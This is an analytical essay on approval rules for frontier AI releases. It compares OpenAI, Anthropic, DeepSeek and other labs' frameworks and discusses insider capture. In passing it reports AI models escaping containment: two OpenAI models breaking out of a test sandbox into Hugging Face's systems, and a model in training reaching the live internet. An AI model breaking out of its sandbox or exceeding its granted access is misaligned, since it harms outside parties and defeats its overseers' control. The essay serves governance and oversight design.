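# Multi-party sign-off for frontier AI releases: design, and resistance to capture by insiders

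## What a sign-off rule is and what it is meant to prevent

A sign-off rule names the people or bodies who must approve a company's decision before it takes effect. The decisions covered here are whether to train a frontier AI model, let employees work with it, or sell access to it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, and these frameworks often include rules on approval. Multi-party sign-off requires more than one approval, so that no executive can release a dangerous model alone.

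Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Willingness can change after a bad quarter or under a new boss. A sign-off rule is a company's attempt to impose the requirement on itself. But the people the rule should restrain have often written it, and they may also appoint the approvers and be able to amend it.

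### From training run to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sequence of three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Other developers may divide the stages at different points, but the order is probably much the same.

Researchers and engineers first assemble data, then train the model on large clusters of computers, often for weeks or months, and test intermediate versions along the way. Evaluation teams measure what the model can do, including harmful things a customer could use it for. Security staff maintain sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep the model off the live internet, and red teams attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

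The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Anyone on the staff may now use the model for ordinary work, a good deal of it programming, and some of that work goes into the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

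External release makes the model available to people outside the developer, sometimes to a few customers before the general public. Product teams build the service around the model, lawyers check what the law requires, safety staff write up the tests for publication, and senior executives set the release date.

A company that put its only checkpoint just before external release would miss harm that its models can cause earlier. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. One model was unreleased and the other was a version without its usual guardrails, and the public never had access to either version. Transformer treats the episode as a failure of internal deployment, while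 OpenAI's own later scheme places sandbox testing in research, an even earlier stage. Outsiders are also less likely to notice trouble at these stages. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, says that external release is followed by public scrutiny, while internal use produces no comparable signals.

### Approvers, advisers and overrides

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Wednesday the head of safety reads the approval file, which contains the test results, safeguard reports and arguments given to the approvers. She finds that the filter for questions about biological weapons let through one in twenty dangerous requests, and she objects.

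Suppose someone objects to a model's release because a filter is faulty. If she is an adviser, the chief executive can read her objection and release the model anyway. If she is an approver, the company can't release the model until she changes her mind or somebody fixes the filter. This power to stop a decision by refusing is a veto. If she is a reviewer after the fact, she examines the model when customers already have it. Her finding may lead to a repair or a withdrawal, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model, and if the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies.

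An override is the power to proceed despite a refusal, or to reverse an approval already given. If the board in this example has an override, the directors can vote to release the model after the head of safety has refused to sign, or to hold it back after she has signed. An override can therefore make a release more or less likely, depending on who holds it and whether it applies to refusals or approvals.

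Job titles don't reliably show which of these roles a person has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), for instance, "oversees" the company's *Preparedness Framework*, but under that framework it makes recommendations that leadership can approve or reject, so here it counts as an adviser. Outside assessors can also have considerable access without a veto. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, and it may say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something that employees told the assessors. These are a reviewer's powers, which can make a bad decision embarrassing and may well deter it, but somebody else still makes the decision.

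With several approvers, the rule must also set how many have to agree. A k-of-n rule requires at least k of n named approvers to say yes, and unanimity is n-of-n. This threshold also determines how many refusals block a release, which is n − k + 1. With five approvers, three refusals block a release if three must agree, two if four must agree, and one if all five must agree, so only unanimity gives each approver an individual veto. Because the rule counts approvals, an approver who never answers has the same effect as one who refuses.

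### Insider capture, and three failures that resemble it

Insider capture occurs when a small group inside the organisation decides the outcome although the rule formally requires wider agreement. A company whose written rule leaves every release to the chief executive may be badly governed, but this is not capture, because the rule gives the chief executive that decision. Suppose instead that the rule requires signatures from the head of safety, the head of security and a committee of the board. The chief executive and the head of product choose the release date between them, and the others sign because they fear for their jobs or because someone left a failed test out of the file. This is capture, because two people made the decision even though everyone the rule names has signed.

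Honest error looks the same from outside as capture, since in both cases a dangerous model is released with every approval in order. With honest error, the approvers were free to refuse and had the available evidence, but they were wrong. This will happen under any sign-off rule, because the evidence has limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the capabilities drawn out in a single attempt as a lower bound on what may emerge once people use the model. An approver can therefore read an accurate file carefully and still approve a model that is more dangerous than testing showed.

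A whole company can also agree on a reckless release. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the developer furthest ahead can use its own models to get further ahead. Under that pressure, safety staff may want to ship as much as sales staff do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, alleges an internal culture that puts growth and fast development above safety. If the allegation is true, it describes a shared priority more than a captured decision, and adding more approvers from inside the company would probably do little about it. Employees quoted by Axios, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...*, feared that company leaders would put profits first, which is closer to capture. Their fear doesn't show that the leaders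 did so, and doing so would count as capture only where a rule gave someone besides the leaders a say.

A lone thief or saboteur is a different problem, because he bypasses the approvers instead of swaying or misleading them. Transformer gives the example of an employee who hands a foreign government a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The usual defence is access control, and OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. That approval resembles a sign-off rule, but it governs who may access a file and would not stop executives from releasing the model through the proper channel.

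In practice the categories overlap, because a common cause (one influence that sways several approvers at once, such as a shared boss, incentive or report) can produce either error or capture. If five approvers rely on one test report that contains an innocent mistake, they all err together. If two executives had the report rewritten, those executives made the decision instead of the approvers. Whoever repairs the rule afterwards needs to know which happened, because better testing would fix the innocent mistake but wouldn't stop the executives.

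### The smallest deciding group

Counting signatures won't detect capture. A better measure is the smallest deciding group, which is the fewest people who could get a release out by using all their real powers.

Take a company with five approvers, of whom four must agree. They are the chief executive, the heads of research, security and safety, and one outside director. On paper a release needs four people. But the three heads report to the chief executive, who can dismiss any of them and appoint a successor the same afternoon. With three compliant heads and his own signature, he has his four approvals. The smallest deciding group is one. (The successors sign too, but he chose them for their signatures, so counting them as deciders would defeat the purpose.)

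Suppose the company changes its rule so that appointing or removing an approver takes a majority of its seven-member board, and the chief executive can no longer do it alone. Under the new rule, a release needs either four approvers to agree or four directors to replace the ones who won't. If those are the only routes, the smallest group that can decide a release rises to four. But if two engineers can together switch the model on for customers, and no system checks whether the approvals exist, the smallest group is two. The easiest route sets this number, so strengthening the others doesn't change it.

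The measure is based on what people have the power to do, not what they intend, so a low number shows only that capture is possible. It also leaves out incentives that can influence approvers without anyone pressuring them. If all five approvers receive a bonus when the model ships on time, the smallest deciding group may still be four, but those four signatures reflect less independent judgement than they appear to.

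Both executives and approvers can capture a sign-off rule. Executives can keep the rule on paper but weaken it in practice by appointing friends as approvers, sending them thin files, or calling the vote the night before the launch. A few approvers can also use a veto to run the company. It is their job to refuse a model whose safeguards fail, but if they refuse every model until the chief executive grants a larger budget or closes a product line they dislike, they are taking decisions that formally belong to other people. The size of the smallest deciding group doesn't measure this danger, since it counts only the people needed to get a release out. It has to be considered together with the size of the blocking group, n − k + 1, which is two in the five-approver company.

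Insiders with bad motives do not always want a release. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may cut back external deployment for competitive gain and keep their best systems for internal use, and they warn that this could let power accumulate undetected. A small group that blocked external release but kept using the model itself would look cautious to outsiders.

### Nuclear keys and bank directors

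The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a well-known military example of the idea that one person should not be able to do certain things alone. When an American Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, two officers compare its code with a sealed code kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. The officers then turn separate launch keys, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

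The two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons is a strong defence against an accident or a rogue officer. It does not protect against the person who gives the order, because the crew's job is to confirm that the order is authentic. The official account has always been that only the president may give that order. In the 1970s an Air Force major, Harold Hering, asked what checks existed against unauthorised launch orders; the Air Force discharged him in 1975. The official account was also incomplete. From the 1950s presidents had secretly authorised some commanders to launch in certain circumstances, which the government did not officially reveal until 1998.

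Banking has the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must share responsibility for a decision or a business. The UK's *Banking Act 1979*, an early legal form of the principle, required that at least two individuals "effectively direct the business" of a licensed institution. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) likewise allows authorities to authorise a bank only if at least two persons effectively direct it. These provisions cover the running of the whole firm, whereas the missile procedure governs a single act. On a natural reading, a second director who signs whatever the first puts in front of him wouldn't be "effectively" directing the business. This is close to the idea behind the smallest deciding group, though requiring two directors doesn't by itself make either of them independent of the other.

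### Fewer bad releases, and good ones on time

A sign-off rule has to reduce bad releases and also let good ones go out on time. A company could avoid every bad release by never releasing anything, but it would also withhold whatever good its models could do, which for Amodei includes faster progress in medicine and science. Most of the choices in designing a rule involve trading some of one aim for the other.

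Developers themselves now say that safety measures delay their work. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it had held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its standards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story in Scripps News, reports that later that month Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on their successors. Amodei, whose company had gone public eleven days earlier, wrote of "costly delays". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he left room for a longer wait if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

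These cases show that caution takes time. They are much weaker evidence of how much delay a second or fifth approver adds, because Anthropic wanted its six weeks to move staff to safety work and build more secure computing systems, which had little to do with collecting signatures. Waiting isn't automatically safe, either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, as quoted by IBTimes UK, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If approvers refuse an external release while hundreds of employees keep using the model, customers lose the benefit and the risks of internal use remain.

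## Who approves releases at the leading labs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is 21 pages long, and one page covers its decision procedure. Most of the rest covers what the company tests for and which safeguards it might use. Other developers' frameworks tend to have similar proportions, so the sign-off rule is often a few sentences near the back. Those sentences are easy to misread because "oversight" and "review" sound as if they include the power to stop a release, but often they don't.

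### Five questions for any framework

To tell who could stop a release, a reader needs to know who prepares the evidence, who makes the recommendation, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and who appoints the people in each of these roles. Appointments are the easiest of these to overlook, and they can change what the other facts mean. If the chief executive makes the decision and also picks the advisers, their agreement is weak evidence that a model is safe.

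The verbs "approves" and "determines" usually mark an approver, while "advises" and "informs" usually mark an adviser. "Oversees" could mean anything from a right to receive reports to a right to cancel the launch, so the reader has to look for another sentence that grants a specific power.

Some approval rules don't name an approver. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, says that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" where the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't identify who gives that approval. In such cases, the approver is usually named in a catch-all clause that gives one person every final decision. OpenAI's clause is in its other document, the *Preparedness Framework*.

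Firm standards can have the same gap. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone has to judge whether the risk reduction is sufficient, and an executive who may do so alone can release a model without admitting to an exception.

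Whether a release needs sign-off also depends on how the lab classifies the model. An executive who can declare a new model to be a minor update can therefore bypass the approvers without having to overrule them.

### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes the procedure. Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that may be good enough at hacking to reach the High threshold. Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The framework doesn't specify which team does this. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.

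If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each one, how well those protections work, how much risk remains, and any weaknesses in the information. The SAG considers which comparable models other companies have released, since these affect how much danger a new one adds.

Once it has both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find that the safeguards fall short and recommend stronger ones or a more limited deployment. It has no option to recommend that the model never be released, so a member who thought no safeguard would be good enough would have to ask for better safeguards instead. OpenAI adds that the SAG will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

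"OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. One person can therefore approve a release, and can do so without the SAG's participation. The framework sets no conditions on the designee, so as written, the CEO could delegate the decision to the executive who had set the launch date.

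Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a k-of-n vote does not determine the SAG's recommendations. If every other member thought the safeguards were inadequate and the chair disagreed, the chair's view could go to the CEO as the group's recommendation.

The board is the only check above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can observe the process, review decisions and require reports from the CEO. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. As worded, this override covers both decisions to release and decisions not to.

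Appendix B doesn't require the CEO to tell the directors about a disputed release beforehand, or to wait for them. If the SAG objects on Wednesday and the CEO releases the model on Friday, the directors may first discuss it the following week, when customers already have the model. If the directors don't act, the release stands, whereas a release that needed their approval would be held up.

On paper, OpenAI's smallest deciding group is one person, the CEO. This arrangement is open, so it doesn't involve insider capture. A CEO who released a model over the SAG's unanimous objection would be following Appendix B, even if critics considered the release reckless.

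The SAG does have some powers earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine what the tests look for. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also decides when to order deep dives on models that may be close to the most dangerous level. If a product team calls a new coding agent a small upgrade and proposes to skip the tests, the SAG can rule that the framework applies, and the team then has to produce the reports. An executive might find it awkward to release the model after that, but he could still do it.

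### What OpenAI's 2026 documents change

The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps this arrangement. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment.

It does require the company to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Recommendations from the SAG and from external experts inform this justification, "as available and appropriate". That phrase could apply only to the external experts or also to the SAG. If it covers the SAG, a justification could be complete without the group's advice, consistent with the CEO's power to decide without it.

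The framework also introduces a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's models in the European Union. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but the framework lists no power for them to refuse a release. Company directors generally have legal powers that a safety policy doesn't list, so the Irish board may have more power than the framework shows.

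There is also some doubt about which main board can reverse a release. The 2025 text places the SSC under the "OpenAI Board of Directors", while the 2026 text places it under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group. OpenAI reorganised between the two texts. The power to reverse a release probably moved to the Foundation's board with the committee, but Appendix B still has the old wording. The text should state clearly which board can stop a launch.

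*Managing frontier AI risk*, in which OpenAI described its safety reviews between stages on 18 November 2026, leaves the SAG's role in those reviews unclear. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the SSC oversees the process. Under Appendix B, the SAG reviews the relevant reports for every deployment the framework covers, so "may" could mean that OpenAI has made consulting the SAG optional. More charitably, it could mean that the November scheme adds checkpoints during research, which the 2025 procedure mostly didn't reach, and that the SAG sees only the harder cases from those checkpoints. The wording fits both readings. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a list of the determinations that must go to the SAG.

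Under either reading, a review can be mandatory at every stage without requiring several people to approve the release. One executive could still decide whether the model has passed.

### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

Appendix B may not last much longer. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was preparing the new version while it had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. (Reinforcement learning is a type of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.)

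OpenAI's April 2025 text is probably still in force, since no new version seems to have appeared by early December. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI posted on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is still working on a framework to codify this. On 10 November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page were about a tool for stopping AI workloads, a model for cybersecurity work, and protections for teenagers. This is weak evidence, since a company can replace a PDF without announcing it.

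The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, which is above High and covers capabilities that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI said then that it had no Critical models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

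"Expect" isn't a promise, so OpenAI didn't break a commitment if the update came late. But the framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and version 2 gives examples of safeguards only for High. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Under Appendix B, the CEO also makes the final decision on whether those safeguards are good enough to lift the halt. As far as anyone outside can tell, OpenAI used the procedure it wrote before it had any Critical models to approve its first one.

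### What is known of OpenAI's practice

Much less is known about how these decisions are made in practice. OpenAI's decision in the autumn to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra shows that its process can end in a delay, but outsiders don't know whether the CEO acted on a recommendation from the SAG or would have delayed the model anyway. If he follows the SAG's advice only when he already agrees with it, the SAG has no influence.

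There is also a dispute over who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Appendix B doesn't require such a team. If the report is right, OpenAI changed who prepares the evidence for approval without having to amend its decision procedure.

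California's lawsuit also concerns practice. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested this claim, and proving the incidents wouldn't by itself show who had approved what. To show that, the state would need both the SAG's recommendations and leadership's decisions. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so a record ought to exist.

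### Anthropic: from two signatures to a risk report

Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff wrote a report on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided together whether to proceed. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body that can appoint a majority of the directors.

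On the natural reading, this was a 2-of-2 rule. Either person could block a release, and the smallest group that could approve one was two people, unless the chief executive could replace the officer. The board and the trust had no vote at this step, but they learned of the decision while there was still time to object. OpenAI's Appendix B doesn't guarantee the company's directors such notice.

On 10 February 2026, in the last weeks of version 2, Anthropic (2026) announced on its page of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence permits either answer, the people who make the judgement effectively choose the outcome, so who they are matters more than it might if a test gave a clear number. The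 announcement calls the result "our determination" and doesn't name anyone, so an outsider can connect it to the two officers only through the policy. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had committed to do, which gave outsiders some of the reasoning.

The page also includes Anthropic's unusually frank account of where it fell short of its policy. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. These were failures in preparing the evidence, and they don't show whether either of the two officers ever refused to sign.

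Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. The old capability report supported a yes-or-no decision on a single model, so approving a Risk Report isn't obviously the same as approving a release. Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, worked on the connection between the two by refining how Anthropic updates its risk assessment between regular reports when an individual model warrants it.

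Version 3.2, a month earlier, gave the LTBT the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. The trust can therefore block a reviewer's appointment, but these powers alone don't let it block the next model release, even if a review it requested finds the Risk Report badly wrong.

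Anthropic's record of changes doesn't identify who must approve a Risk Report, and it doesn't include any requirement that the board or the trust approve a release. The record is only a summary of the policy, so someone may still hold these powers. Someone comparing versions 2 and 3 would need to check the current policy for who accepts a Risk Report and whether a new model can be released before that acceptance.

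### If the board had to say yes

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has suggested that boards sign off on models above a certain capability level. At OpenAI, where the directors may reverse a release, such models would instead need their approval first. A board too busy, divided or uninformed to act would then hold up the release, rather than letting it stand as it does under Appendix B.

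If a majority of a seven-member board also had to agree, releasing a model above the capability threshold would need approval from the CEO and at least four directors, one of whom may be the CEO. The threshold limits the directors' workload, because they would meet only about the most dangerous models, not every update.

The weak point is the classification of models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the CEO makes all final decisions. If those include whether a model has reached the level that requires a board vote, he could avoid the vote by finding that the model fell just short.

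A board vote of this kind would work only if somebody other than the CEO settled which models need one.

### DeepSeek: a committee that must approve

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, does name an approver, its new AI Technology Ethics Committee, in a risk policy released on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers and can't publish the weights of a model in the top two, L2 and L3, without the committee's approval. L1 models are less capable, in the relevant area of risk, than the strongest model whose weights are already public. L2 models match or exceed that model but fall short of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels. L3 models reach the frontier.

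DeepSeek's permission to offer a model on its website, or to other companies' software, doesn't include permission to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek also plans to test models it is considering releasing for download with the protections of its online service switched off, because those protections don't come with the weights.

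The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. The press accounts don't cover who appoints the members or how they vote, so the smallest number who could approve or block a release is unclear. With seven members, a simple majority would take four approvals, and four refusals would block a release. Under a unanimity rule, any one member could block it. If the chair decides after hearing the others, as at OpenAI's SAG, the chair alone would approve releases and the other six would only advise.

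These details may exist inside the company, since the published document is, according to its title, a summary of the policy (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

A less obvious weakness of the tiers is that one approval can remove later models from the committee's control. A model needs the committee's approval only if it at least matches the strongest public model, so the standard rises whenever any company publishes a stronger one. If the committee approves an L2 release, that model may become the new standard, and DeepSeek could then publish slightly weaker models as L1, after the usual safety assessments but without a committee vote. There is a case for this, since a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is available to everybody.

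There is almost no practice to report yet. Exame notes that DeepSeek hasn't identified any model that has lost open access under the policy, and 刘 considers it an open question whether AI companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

These five companies all published frameworks in 2025. The wording described here dates from that year, and the companies may since have replaced it.

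The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had corporate governance bodies review and approve the response when a model reached an early-warning level for a dangerous capability. It listed three internal councils as examples but didn't specify which of them had to agree. Under Microsoft's framework, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision based on a written recommendation. Amazon's senior leadership had to approve the safeguards before the company deployed a model that had crossed a critical threshold. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI made designated owners responsible for reducing particular risks, but that responsibility doesn't in itself give them the power to veto a release.

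Most of these texts are vague about who approves a release, though their use of the word "approve" makes them look stronger than OpenAI's. "Senior leadership" could be twelve people or two, and a company can change who belongs to it without amending the framework. A rule that permits delegates gives the company even more discretion over who decides. OpenAI's Appendix B concentrates power in one person, but a reader can tell who that person is.

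### The rules side by side

A dash in the table marks a point that the texts and reports discussed above don't settle.

| Developer and text | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can reverse | Appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* v2 (April 2025) | Staff; team not named | SAG, with its chair making the group's final decisions | CEO or designee | Board | CEO or designee appoints the SAG and its chair |
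| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* v2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Staff | — | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer together | — | — |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* v3.3 (May 2026) | — | External reviewers may assess Risk Reports | — | — | LTBT approves the choice of external reviewers |
| Yicai Global on DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) | — | — | Ethics committee of at least seven, for L2 and L3 weights | — | — |
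| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | — | — | Governance bodies, with three councils as examples | — | — |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff | Staff, in writing | Executive officers or their delegates | — | — |
| Amazon (2025) | Staff | — | Senior leadership | — | — |
| Meta (2025) | Staff | — | A leadership team | — | — |
| xAI (2025) | — | — | — | — | — |

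## Deciding which steps need approval

Besides releasing models, a company starts training runs, lets its own staff use models, connects models to the internet and removes filters. No committee could approve every such decision, so whoever writes the approval rule has to work out which ones the company could undo, and what it would lose if approval came only at a later step.

### What a company can take back

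A company can stop a large training run at any time and lose only time and money, but stopping may not undo harm the model has already done. Such harm is possible because models now train partly by carrying out tasks with software tools. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got onto the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Approvers who first see a model after training have had no say in its training conditions, and they will find it harder to refuse because the company has already spent the money. The closed training environment and the permissions inside it therefore probably need approval most, more than the purchase of computing time.

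In principle, a developer can withdraw a model's new tools or internet access just as easily. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's "Control Room" can halt further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. But nobody can recall an email the model has sent or undo a break-in. Granting access may only require changing a setting, so without an approval step, the approvers may not hear of it until something goes wrong.

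Internal deployment is partly reversible. A company can withdraw its employees' access in an afternoon, but finding and checking all the code the model had written by then would take much longer, and some of that code may have gone into the next model.

A company can also restore a safeguard it has removed, but users keep any dangerous instructions they got in the meantime. Removing the safeguard also undermines earlier approvals, because the approvers signed off on a model that had it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Executives will most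 want to use this clause when a competitor is ahead, which is a good reason to require approval for the decision.

In a limited preview, the company can end the risk by closing a few accounts. According to a reply by Amodei that thezvi reproduced, Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, until it had stronger safeguards in June. Previews also produce evidence that laboratory tests can't. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." That argument is good where the likely faults are wrong answers and clumsy features, but weak where a single user could do great damage. A rule might require fewer approvals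 for a preview with a fixed number of users and an end date, since a preview without those limits can become a general release that nobody approved.

After a general release, the company can still switch the service off, but by then customers have built products on the model and competitors may have trained their own models on its answers. Deciding on approval this late amounts to deciding whether to recall the model. Published weights can't be recalled, so a rule should require separate approval to publish them, as DeepSeek's does.

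### Triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes approval necessary. The simplest is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Staff can estimate it before a run begins and there is little room to dispute the number, so it is the only trigger of much use before the model exists. But compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can give models new abilities with less training than before.

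Capability thresholds are closer to what matters, but the company has to build and test the model before it can apply them, and the tests often leave room for doubt. So it matters a lot whether approval is required only once a model is confirmed to have crossed a threshold, or as soon as nobody can rule it out. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it had not yet gathered the evidence to confirm this. A rule triggered only by confirmation would not have required approval in the meantime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the more cautious practice of treating models as over a threshold when the company couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

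Approval rules based on compute or capability miss changes in how a model is used when the model itself stays much the same. In November 2022, for example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by putting a chat window on a model from a family it already offered to developers, and the product reached an enormous public. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, then a director, that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and isn't a neutral witness, since she works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. Her account still shows how a company can greatly change who uses a model without a new training run to draw attention to it.

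OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines capability with change of use. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The framework gives four examples:

- every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
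- a significant change in the conditions of an existing deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune the model or publishing its weights, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- incremental updates, or smaller models distilled from larger ones, with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability.

OpenAI also selects a checkpoint during development for review if its forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk.

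This list is good because it covers weights and internal agents, which a list of product launches alone would miss. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as "significant", "substantial" or "plausible".

### Who rules that a case falls under the rule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides ambiguous cases, which is better than leaving them to the team that wants to launch. But it can only rule on the cases it hears about, and a product manager who thinks an update is clearly minor has no reason to refer it.

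OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 is an example. According to CyberScoop, when security researchers raised concerns about the model, OpenAI pointed to the "plausible chance" wording and to a 2023 post saying it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 was not very dangerous, but it isn't clear from outside whether the SAG made that ruling or somebody else decided the SAG didn't need to make one.

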